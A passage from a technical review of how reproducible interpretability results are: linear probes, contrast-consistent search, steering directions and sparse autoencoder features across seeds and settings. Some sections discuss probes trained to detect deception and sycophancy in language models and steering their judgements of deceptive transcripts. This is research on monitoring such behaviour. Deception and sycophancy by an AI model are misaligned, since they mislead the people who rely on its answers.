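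More data or better tuning may not help if the test examples differ in kind from the training examples. Kramár and colleagues' attention probe, trained only on short prompts, missed 88% of the attacks hidden in very long ones, even though they had picked it from 100 seeds. After training on long prompts it missed 1.3%, but the training cost 22 times as much. Attention probes did well on public datasets where the training and test examples were alike. Part of the large gap between architectures in the Gemini study therefore reflects how well each design handles long prompts, and the gap might be smaller if the training and test prompts were similar in length.

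The benefit of extra negative examples also depended on the test data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim applied their email probes to spam in text messages, the average gain with 1 to 10 positive examples shrank from 0.045 to 0.012. At a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, the probes trained with extra negatives caught slightly less spam than those trained on balanced data.

Which training method gives the more accurate probe can change when the test data differ from the training data. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared mean-difference probes with logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B. For deception, using only the last token, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.996 on held-out examples similar to the training data, and the mean-difference probe had 0.948. On new kinds of deception, logistic regression fell to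 0.571, close to chance, while the mean-difference probe scored 0.696. When scores were averaged over all tokens, logistic regression was the best probe on the new examples, at 0.722. For sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim, both last-token probes beat both averaging probes, probably because the sentences differed only near the end.

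## Does a retrained probe find the same direction?

Probes with nearly equal accuracy can have very different weight vectors. This hardly matters when a probe is used only for classification, but some researchers use the direction itself. They interpret it as the network's representation of a property, add it to the activations to change the model's behaviour (steering), or remove it to test whether its absence affects performance. All of these uses depend on whether retraining would produce the same direction.

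### Equal accuracy, different directions

Suppose the activations have two dimensions. Positive examples lie at (1 + z, z) and negative ones at (−1 + z, z), where z encodes something unrelated, such as the length of the text, and varies evenly between −0.9 and 0.9. The directions (1, 0) and (1, −1) both classify every example correctly, although the cosine between them is only 0.71. The direction (1, 0) is the difference between the class means, while (1, −1) cancels z and gives the maximum margin. Logistic regression therefore turns from (1, 0) towards (1, −1) as its penalty shrinks, while its accuracy stays at 100%.

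Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, distinguish the direction that separates two classes from the direction in which an activation has to move to become its opposite. In this example, adding (2, 0) to a negative example produces the positive example with the same z. Adding (1, −1) also moves it across the boundary, but to (z, z − 1), which is a positive example with z lowered by 1. Steering with (1, −1) would therefore also change the encoded length, often to a value outside the range of the data. Similarly, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* builds its steering directions from class means rather than from its probes' weights, because the weights also serve to cancel noise.

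Removing the two directions also gives different results. Removing the (1, 0) component leaves only z. Once the (1, −1) component is removed, a new probe can still classify 78% of the examples correctly, so a researcher who removed this direction and saw little change in the model might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the property.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a way to train a probe for truth without labels, and its directions are the best-studied. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a method that would still work where people can't judge whether a model's answers are true. For each yes-no question, the program writes one statement that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and records the activations φ⁺ and φ⁻. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from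 every φ⁺ and the average "No" activation from every φ⁻, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "Yes". The probe then gives each statement a probability of being true, p = σ(θ·φ + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss for one question is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the probabilities of the two statements add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, so the confidence term, on the right, rewards a low probability for one of the statements. The lowest loss for a probe that ignores its input is 0.2, when it always outputs 0.4. A loss of 0 requires a probability of 1 for one statement and 0 for the other.

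Swapping all of a perfect probe's ones and zeros doesn't change the loss, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues take whichever assignment gives the higher test accuracy, though they also describe a way to decide without labels.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the ambiguity extends to any yes-no property of the questions, such as having an odd number of words. A probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to questions with the property, and the reverse to all others, has a loss of 0. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express such a rule or that training would find it.

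The CCS loss isn't convex, unlike the cross-entropy of an ordinary linear probe, so different starts can lead to different solutions. Burns and colleagues start from a random θ of length 1 and train for 1,000 passes through the data, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.01. They do this ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss. This discards runs that get stuck at a high loss, but it can't distinguish a solution that tracks truth from others with equally low losses. Averaged over five models, the method was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels.

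### Agreement among CCS probes

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, measured how similar the directions are. They trained 20 CCS probes for each of the 20 combinations of five datasets and four sets of activations (from DeBERTa, GPT-Neo, and the encoder and decoder of UnifiedQA). The table shows the averages and some individual cases.

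| Activations and task | CCS accuracy | Supervised accuracy | Cosine among CCS probes | Cosine of CCS with supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 cases | 71% | 87% | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| GPT-Neo, all five tasks | 55% | 76% | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| DeBERTa, product reviews | 95% | 95% | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| UnifiedQA encoder, film reviews | 92% | 93% | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| UnifiedQA encoder, textual entailment | 52% | 71% | 0.97 | 0.02 |

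Random directions had an average cosine of about 0.02 with the CCS probes, so even 0.36 is far above chance. But a cosine of 0.78 is still an angle of 39 degrees.

The film reviews are the clearest example of probes with similar accuracy but different directions. The CCS probes were within a point of the supervised probe's accuracy, but their directions differed from its by 67 degrees. Because the CCS probes agreed closely with each other, this difference must come mainly from the objective, not the seed. On textual entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another), the CCS probes agreed even more closely but were barely better than guessing, so agreement between restarts is poor evidence that a probe has found truth.

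High accuracy doesn't identify a unique direction either. Untrained random probes averaged 64% accuracy, and reached 81% on the product reviews with DeBERTa. Part of this accuracy comes from using labels to choose the better of the two sign assignments, but 81% is too high for that to be the main reason, so many directions evidently carry some information about the answer.

### A loss with one parameter

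To find out what CCS looks for, Fry and colleagues designed a simpler loss for a direction θ of length 1:

L = λσ_m² − (1 − λ)σ_d²

Here σ_d² is the average of (θ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻))², which is large when the two statements of a pair are far apart along θ, and σ_m² is the average of (θ·(φ⁺ + φ⁻))², which is zero when every pair lies symmetrically around the origin. With λ = 0, only separation counts, so the best θ is the first principal component of the differences, the direction in which they vary most. With λ near 1, symmetry counts far more than separation.

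Fry and colleagues chose λ to match CCS as closely as possible. Every value they chose was between 0.90 and 0.99, and the average cosine with the CCS probes was 0.63. At λ = 0.98, a direction has a negative loss only if σ_d is more than seven times σ_m. CCS therefore seems to favour directions along which the pairs are far apart relative to how asymmetric they are.

That choice of λ isn't always the most accurate. Choosing λ by accuracy on labelled training examples instead gave values from 0 to 0.99. Test accuracy then averaged 75.6%, compared with 71.1% for CCS, and the average cosine with CCS fell to 0.38. For yes-no questions about a passage, with UnifiedQA's encoder, moving λ from 0.975 to 0 raised accuracy from 52% to 78% and lowered the cosine with CCS from 0.80 to 0.02, so changing this one setting can make the direction almost perpendicular to the CCS direction. The comparison somewhat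 favours the new loss because CCS had no labels to tune with, and without labels a user wouldn't know which λ to choose.

Schouten and Bloem reach a similar view of CCS by removing terms from its loss. On statements about cities, accuracy fell from 99% to 70% without the confidence term, but only to 98% without the consistency term. Preventing the "always 0.5" solution in other ways didn't restore the accuracy, so the confidence term must do more than rule out that solution. It also draws the search towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. Without the confidence term, a direction in which the activations don't vary at all counts as perfectly consistent.

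They therefore minimize inconsistency relative to this variation, which turns the search into an eigenvalue problem that a program can solve directly, with no starting point or step size. The result no longer depends on the seed, which had a large effect on some datasets. On one test of textual entailment, for example, CCS accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points over 30 seeds. On most datasets, the new probes were about as accurate as the median CCS run. The eigenvalues suggest that CCS was unreliable on some datasets because their pairs differ in more than one prominent feature. Solving the problem directly always gives the same direction for these datasets, but it may not be the direction the user wanted.

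### Other directions that work as well

In *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*, Roger (2023) ran CCS with ten seeds per dataset and also found similar directions where the probes were accurate. He then trained a series of probes, each constrained to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 probes. With UnifiedQA, excluding the original CCS direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. The restarts agreed because the search is biased toward one of several directions that work about equally well.

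When Roger removed the difference between the class means instead, both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50% accuracy. This can happen even when 20 perpendicular directions each predict the answer. Suppose 20 coordinates each hold the same value plus a little independent noise. Each coordinate alone is a good probe, and removing one leaves 19 others. But the difference between the class means points equally along all 20, so removing it subtracts their average from each and leaves only noise. The effect of removing a direction therefore depends heavily on which accurate probe it came from.

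### Truth or the most prominent feature

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether CCS would find a different feature if one stood out more than truth. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of their film review prompts and "Shed" to the rest, then trained probes with 50 seeds on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The probes' accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance. The runs differed only in their random starting weights, but many produced a probe that distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy and others did not.

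A less artificial test used texts about companies and other topics. The prompt described a character, Alice, who always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On those texts, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's answer, and most of the rest predicted the correct one. Someone who trained only one probe could therefore have concluded either that it detects Alice's answer or that it detects the correct one. Keeping the run with the lowest loss isn't a principled fix, because both answers satisfy the consistency that the loss measures.

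Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, respond by removing prominent distractions before training. "Banana" appears in both statements of a pair, so one might expect it to cancel in their difference. But a model may represent "positive" followed by "Banana" differently from "positive" followed by "Shed", and subtracting a single average from all "positive" statements leaves that difference in place. Their method therefore works as follows:

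1. Average the two activations of each pair, which largely cancels the answer but keeps what the statements have in common.
2. Group similar averages into clusters, for example one for "Banana" and one for "Shed".
3. Normalize the φ⁺ and the φ⁻ separately within each cluster.
4. Train CCS or another unsupervised probe on the result.

This remedy raised the average accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 on Mistral-7B with distracting words. The accuracy of a probe based on the first principal component rose from 0.51 to 0.81, while logistic regression with labels scored 0.94. The remedy works for features that divide the prompts into clusters, but Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish what the model knows from what the model represents a character as believing. They also tried to replicate the experiment with Alice and company texts on three other models, but ordinary CCS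 was already highly accurate on those models. The split between seeds may therefore be specific to certain models or prompts.

### Supervised probes

Labels remove much of this ambiguity, because the probe has to predict the chosen property. The theory in the second section predicts that, with a squared-weight penalty, converged runs will find the same direction (a cosine of 1) whatever the seed or optimizer. Changing the penalty should turn the direction, by up to 45 degrees in the two-dimensional example above. Without a penalty, Adam and gradient descent should approach different directions, and a large random initialization should keep affecting the direction for a long time. These predictions appear to be untested on real language models, since the available measurements vary the training data and not the seed, penalty or optimizer.

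*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) checks whether its probe directions are stable, using a test that any probe user could run. It trains each probe on only 32 pairs of examples in 2,048 dimensions, so high accuracy is weak evidence about the direction. It therefore resamples the pairs 200 times, retrains the probe each time, and calls the direction stable if the average cosine with the original exceeds 0.8. This threshold is fairly lenient, because if two retrained directions each have a cosine of 0.8 with the original and deviate from it independently, their cosine with each other is only about 0.64.

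The cosine also depends on how activations are scaled, so cosines from papers that scale them differently aren't directly comparable. Users often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, which changes the angle between any two weight vectors. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares directions in a language model with those in a successor. Without rescaling, the cosines for one model ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the part of the data, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated them. The paper therefore expresses both directions in the same units before comparing them.

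### Do different directions have the same effect?

For steering, the angle between two probe directions matters only if it changes what the model does. Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama-3.1-8B while it read a transcript, then asked it whether the assistant in the transcript had been deceptive. They measured the shift in its answer on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. They scaled each direction so that one unit covered the distance between the class averages. Mean-difference and logistic-regression probes both had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out examples similar to the training data. Steering by two units shifted the answer by 1.53 with the mean-difference direction and by 0.13 with the logistic-regression direction.

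The mean difference didn't always steer best. For sycophancy, a probe that learned which tokens to weight gave the steadiest shift. The other steering directions came from averages over the whole reply, which diluted the difference near its end. The result also depended on the measure of success. Steering by one unit along the mean-difference direction shifted the model's judgement of transcripts away from sycophancy by 0.53, but a language model judge rated the replies written under the same steering 9.71 out of 10 for sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio chose the layers using mean-difference probes, which slightly favours that method.

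Other evidence suggests that very different directions can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, approximate the change in a model's output as Jv, where v is the steering vector and J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activations. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, so we can't tell them apart from the output. The argument holds for small changes and requires a v₀ that has no effect on any of the prompts in question, because J varies from prompt to prompt.

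One study compared mean-difference vectors with first principal components for five traits, such as politeness, in two models. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the average trait scores of the texts produced with them differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the mean difference had a similarly small effect, about 0.13 standard deviations on average, but this would hardly change the direction if the mean difference were much longer than 1.

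These comparisons are between two steered versions of the model, so the results would also be nearly equal if neither vector had much effect. The pair with a cosine of −0.54 makes this a real possibility, since vectors that point in largely opposite directions would not be expected to push the output the same way. A comparison with unsteered text would show whether Venkatesh and Kurapath found interchangeable directions or weak ones. The same test on supervised probes trained with different penalties would show whether the differences predicted by theory matter in practice.

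## Do a sparse autoencoder's features return when it is retrained?

A linear probe gives one direction, while a sparse autoencoder gives thousands, and researchers often interpret each one as a concept the network uses. Many of these directions don't return when the autoencoder is retrained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, and two runs that differed only in the random seed shared 30% of their features.

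### Training objective and settings

A sparse autoencoder turns a layer's activations h into a list of feature activations z, then rebuilds h from z:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which is what it adds to the reconstruction. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Training minimizes the average of

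‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖z‖₁

In the ReLU version, σ replaces negative values with zero, and the L1 penalty α‖z‖₁ keeps most features inactive. The TopK version keeps only the k largest entries of z, so it needs no penalty. Implementations usually fix the length of every decoder vector at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the decoder vectors.

The dictionary size (the number of features) and α or k are objective settings. The learning rate, initialization, seed and amount of training are search settings. As with CCS, the loss isn't convex, so the seed can change the result.

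### Matching the features of two runs

The order of the features is arbitrary, so feature 17 in one run need not correspond to feature 17 in another. To compare two runs, a program computes the cosine similarity between every decoder vector in the first and every one in the second. It then either matches each feature to its nearest neighbour or uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose feature A has cosines of 0.9 and 0.75 with features C and D of the other run, and feature B has cosines of 0.8 and 0.1 with them. C is the nearest neighbour of both A and B, but the Hungarian algorithm pairs A with D and B with C, because 0.75 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1.

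Such conflicts are rare in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two rules matched nearly the same set of features, with a Jaccard index of 0.978.

Two features usually count as a match if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. That is generous for "the same direction" but far above chance. With two random dictionaries of 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions, a typical feature's best match would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15. Matched features also tend to activate on the same tokens. In Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, the activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while a feature's second-best match had a correlation of 0.03 or less.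 Gerasimov and colleagues found that a stricter threshold lowered the share of features that counted as stable for every type of autoencoder they tested, but the types' ranking by stability stayed the same.

Requiring the encoder vectors to agree can affect the percentage of shared features more than the threshold does. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as shared only if the encoder and decoder matchings pair it with the same feature and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied this rule to autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits. In one configuration, 48% of features had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% met the full rule. Percentages from papers that use different rules are therefore not comparable.

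Averaging the similarity of all matched pairs requires no threshold, and *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should report such a score routinely. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports this average along with the average for two random dictionaries of the same size. But an average of 0.6 could mean that every feature changed somewhat, or that half returned almost exactly and half not at all.

### How many features return

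Paulo and Belrose paired features from different training runs and found that the pairs fell into two groups, close counterparts and nearly unrelated features. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, two runs with 32,768 features shared 42% of them. With nine seeds, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the other eight runs. That share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its similarity to its assigned partner in another run was only 0.10.

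All these runs used the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues also kept both fixed and note that this probably makes features easier to match, so features found by teams working independently may match even less often.

Paulo and Belrose also found that TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, even when the same number of features were active. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the drawbacks of the extra stability. They trained many autoencoders with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated each feature's reappearance probability, which is the share of other runs that contain a decoder vector whose cosine similarity to the feature's own is at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if this share is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction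 captures.

| Type | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The ReLU version is by far the most stable, but it reconstructs the activations less well. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, reconstructs them nearly as well as TopK, with about a third as many unstable features.

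### Dictionary size and the number of active features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg compared training runs with different random seeds at three dictionary sizes. They trained TopK autoencoders on the output of a Gemini embedding model, which turns a text into a list of 3,072 numbers. They counted the largest possible number of one-to-one matches between decoder vectors with a cosine of at least 0.7. The last column compares the original run with one of the same size that had 128 active features.

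| Features | Active features | Matched with another seed | Matched with the 128-active run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 (91.8%) | 389 (76.0%) |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,949 (72.0%) |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 16,466 (50.3%) |

The drop to 54.5% may not be due to size alone, because the largest dictionary also had twice as many active features. Paulo and Belrose varied the two settings separately and found that raising either one reduced the overlap. In the GPT-2 results above, doubling the active features from 32 to 64 lowered the stable share by about 10 percentage points. The drop here is more than 32 points, so the number of active features probably explains only part of it.

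Insufficient training may explain another part. All three sizes had the same number of training steps, but the average feature was active on about 0.8% of inputs in the middle dictionary and 0.2% in the largest, so features in the largest had about a quarter as many examples to learn from.

Enlarging the dictionary can make features more or less stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 on layer 4 of GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9%. On layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the same change raised it from 6% to 47%.

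Peng and colleagues interpret their counts more optimistically. The share of matched features falls as dictionaries grow, but their number rises from 470 to 17,856. They prove that if activations are sparse combinations of a fixed set of directions, larger well-trained dictionaries recover more of the most common directions, given a suitable number of active features. On this view, common features should return and rare ones may not. In the 4,096-feature dictionary, 2,974 features had a match in every larger dictionary, as did 2,979 features in its retrained version, which is consistent with this view. The theorem assumes that training comes close to the best possible loss, and it guarantees the recovery of far fewer directions than the experiments suggest.

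Agreement between runs can almost disappear when too many features are active. Lim and colleagues trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each setting, and called a feature stable if both other runs contained a match. The stable share was 64.2% with 64 active features, 55.7% with 128 and 3.4% with 256. With 256, 69% of features never fired, but only about 16% of the rest were stable. Lowering the matching threshold to suit that dictionary raised the share of matches to at most 15%. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so a limit of 256 active features hardly restricts how the autoencoder can reconstruct them. This probably leaves many dictionaries about equally good.

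### Similar scores from different features

Someone who compares runs only by their overall scores may miss this. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) insert an autoencoder's reconstruction into GPT-2 and train the autoencoder to preserve the model's output probabilities. The training objective includes an L1 penalty but no term for reconstruction error. This end-to-end autoencoder needed 27.5 active features per token, compared with 69.4 for a standard one, for about the same loss of prediction quality.

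End-to-end autoencoders trained with two different seeds, which also changed the training data, had nearly the same trade-off between active features and prediction quality, but their features were quite different. The standard autoencoders, which also had an L1 penalty, learned similar features with both seeds, consistent with the results for ReLU versions above. Adding a loss term that preserves the activations of later layers made the end-to-end features similar across seeds too. Matching output probabilities alone evidently doesn't determine which route the computation takes through those layers, and the overall scores don't show which route a run produced.

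### What unstable features contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the disagreement between runs matters less than the counts suggest. For their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 64 active features, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They then removed random sets of features from the reconstruction and measured the damage. Because stable features fire on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on only 0.18%, the team removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still hardly changed the explained variance and had only a modest effect on GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more harm.

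This is an average over ordinary text. Many unstable features respond to letter patterns, such as words that start with "Tro", while stable ones more often respond to phrases or grammatical roles. A feature for a rare string has little effect on the average, but it could still matter to a researcher looking for that string.

The unstable features' decoder vectors were spread over fewer dimensions than those of an equal number of stable features. Their effective rank was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable features. The leading dimensions from one run described another run's unstable features nearly as well as the other run's own leading dimensions did. So the runs seem to find the same region of activation space but divide it up differently.

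Two training runs can learn different features that reconstruct the activations equally well. Suppose part of the activations is spread evenly in all directions of a ten-dimensional subspace. Ten perpendicular directions and their opposites, 20 features in all, can rebuild every point in this subspace exactly, with ten features active at a time. Any rotation of these 20 features within the subspace works equally well. If two runs learn random rotations, a feature from one run has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with some feature from the other only about 16% of the time, although both sets span the same subspace.

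Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produces all of those in GPT-2. GPT-2's unstable features are also "lower-rank" only in a relative sense, because they still occupy some 450 to 500 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of any vector, so the overlap is most informative where a few dimensions are enough.

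Lim and colleagues found that features with many close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to return than isolated ones. This fits the account above less easily, and they had expected the opposite because a crowded region leaves room for rotation. The result makes stability partly predictable without retraining. A classifier using six statistics from a single run, including crowding and firing frequency, predicted which features were stable with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency alone. It worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it reached 0.77 after the statistics were rescaled to that model, but did worse than chance without rescaling.

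Stability also reflects something the network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most stable features disappeared, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well.

### Pooling features across seeds

If many features recur, a user can collect them from several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Train several autoencoders with different seeds.
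2. Go through all their features and add each one to a pool unless its cosine with a feature already there is 0.7 or more.
3. Estimate how often each pooled feature reappears across the runs.
4. Start a new autoencoder from the 16,384 features that reappear most often, and train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The new autoencoder explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. An autoencoder built from the features that reappear least often did worse than one trained from random weights for the same number of tokens. A modest number of source runs provided enough stable features to fill most of the new dictionary.

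Results for other abilities were more mixed. On SAEBench, a set of standard tests, scores rose from 0.656 to 0.673 for predicting labels from a single feature and from 0.818 to 0.850 for automatic descriptions. Scores fell on two tests of whether removing features affects only the intended concept, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090. The preserved variance is more informative than the added stability, because selecting for recurrence makes the dictionary more stable almost by construction, as with the circuit methods that vote over runs.

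During the final training, some of the selected features shifted towards directions that reappear less often. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that such directions help reconstruction and are not just random artifacts. Pooling also discards the rare features by design, so it can't help someone who needs one of them.

### Training length, initialization and learning rate

Longer training makes features more likely to return, up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Training length may also explain a large gap between two studies of the same layer of Pythia-70M. Fewer than 10% of Jedryszek and Crook's features had a decoder match in another run when trained without a weight penalty, while Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features were stable. Jedryszek and Crook's dictionary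 was twice as large, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.

The best evidence on initialization comes from Jedryszek and Crook's autoencoders for handwritten digits. Starting each feature with matching encoder and decoder vectors, and fixing the length of its decoder vector, raised the share of features with a decoder match from 4% to 48%. They changed both settings at once, so the effect of the starting vectors alone is unknown.

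A shared seed can also make features match across autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect this contributed to an earlier finding that features match well between neighbouring layers.

Jedryszek and Crook also added a squared-weight penalty, which gives a linear probe a single optimum. On Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of live features that met the full matching rule from under 2% to about 35%. But with 40 active features per token, it also cut the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared features rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would give much the same result, but they did not test this.

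Braun and colleagues found that learning rates above their default of 0.0005 left fewer live features for the same prediction quality, though the number active per token could then rise slowly during training. They did not check whether the surviving features were the same ones.

### A wrongly chosen sparsity level

As with CCS probes, agreement between seeds doesn't guarantee that the features are right. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows how too strict a sparsity limit can distort them. It uses artificial data with five known features, of which two are active on average. When the autoencoder could use only 1.8 on average, it mixed correlated features. If the first feature tended to occur with the other four, the directions learned for those four contained some of the first. If it tended to be absent when they were present, those directions contained a negative amount of it. When the features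 were uncorrelated, there was no mixing. Since the mixing helps to meet the sparsity limit, a new seed should reproduce it.

Peng and colleagues found similar mixtures in their smaller dictionaries, which also agree best across seeds. One feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary responded to the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers, while the 131,072-feature dictionary had separate features for them. They also looked for a feature that detects words beginning with "a". It worked well in the smallest dictionary, got worse in medium-sized ones as features for "ab" or "ap" detected some of those words instead, and recovered in the largest. When they gave the smaller dictionaries 128 active features, as many as the largest had, the dip disappeared.

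## How should sensitivity be measured, and what reduces it?

The studies in the preceding sections varied different settings over different ranges and measured similarity in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare. To find out how sensitive a particular result is, a researcher has to rerun the method according to a plan. Statisticians and psychologists call this multiverse analysis, which *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) describes as repeating an analysis under a set of defensible combinations of choices and checking whether the finding holds.

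### Testing one conclusion

Suppose a researcher has used a learned mask on one photograph and concluded that the classifier recognises the dog by its collar and not by its face. A test could go as follows:

1. State the conclusion in advance, in a form that a program can check, such as "the mask covers more of the collar than of the face".
2. List the values of each setting that a competent user might choose.
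3. Check convergence by doubling the number of steps and comparing the explanations as well as the losses.
4. Repeat every configuration with several seeds.
5. Vary the settings jointly.
6. Report how often the conclusion holds, for single photographs as well as on average, and how many runs failed.

The choice of values to test can make a method look fragile if it includes extremes that nobody would use, or stable if the range is too narrow. Mahale, whose study of circuits varied seven settings, took every value from a published implementation, fixed the plan before the main run and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome. *Agentic Path Maps* warns that testing too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide real effects. Another approach, described in the German research centre DFKI's catalogue of explanation metrics, is to adjust a setting gradually and note where the explanations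 stop changing. The stable range this finds is not necessarily useful, because heatmaps also stop changing once a blur is strong enough to erase the whole image.

Varying settings together takes more runs than varying them one at a time, but it can reveal interactions that one-at-a-time tests miss. With three settings of three values each, changing one setting at a time takes 7 configurations and the full grid takes 27, or 135 runs with five seeds each. In Mahale's study, 79% of the variance in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale) came from the combination of two settings, the value that replaces a removed connection's activation and the kind of corrupted prompt. The replacement value alone accounted for 4%. If the full grid is too large, a random sample of it can still reveal such interactions.

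Mahale summarizes the results with a flip rate, the probability that two randomly chosen configurations lead to different conclusions:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of configurations and n_c is the number that lead to conclusion c. If eight of ten configurations point to the collar and two to the face, F is 1 − (56 + 2)/90, or about 0.36. The share of the most common conclusion, here 80%, is easier to interpret. Mahale proposes accepting circuit evidence in regulatory filings only if this share reaches a threshold fixed in advance. The circuits reached 41%, below the loosest threshold of 80%.

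Pooling all the configurations can also be misleading. Mahale's circuits were more stable than random circuits of equal size, but they looked less stable over the whole grid, with a flip rate of 73% against 68%. Random circuits of 1,000 connections or more touch every component of the network, so they all produced the same statement, which made random circuits look stable overall. Failed runs also skewed the pooled results. The share of configurations that produced no circuit ranged from 0.3% to 78% depending on the evaluation metric, so one metric dominated the remaining results.

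*Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) reports that researchers usually present such results as histograms or as specification curves, which sort the outcomes from lowest to highest and show the settings behind each one. To find the most influential setting, they often fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the settings. The paper cautions that the resulting influence scores are only as good as the regression. A regression without interaction terms would have missed most of what determined Mahale's circuit sizes.

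### Agreement within and between configurations

A similarity score between two configurations means little without a score between repeated runs of the same configuration. Suppose a researcher trains ten probes at each of two step sizes, with a different seed every time, and compares their directions by cosine similarity. This gives 45 pairs within each configuration and 100 pairs between them. The table shows three invented outcomes.

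| Average within a configuration | Average between the two | Between ÷ within | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.98 | The step size has little visible effect |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.42 | The step size matters |
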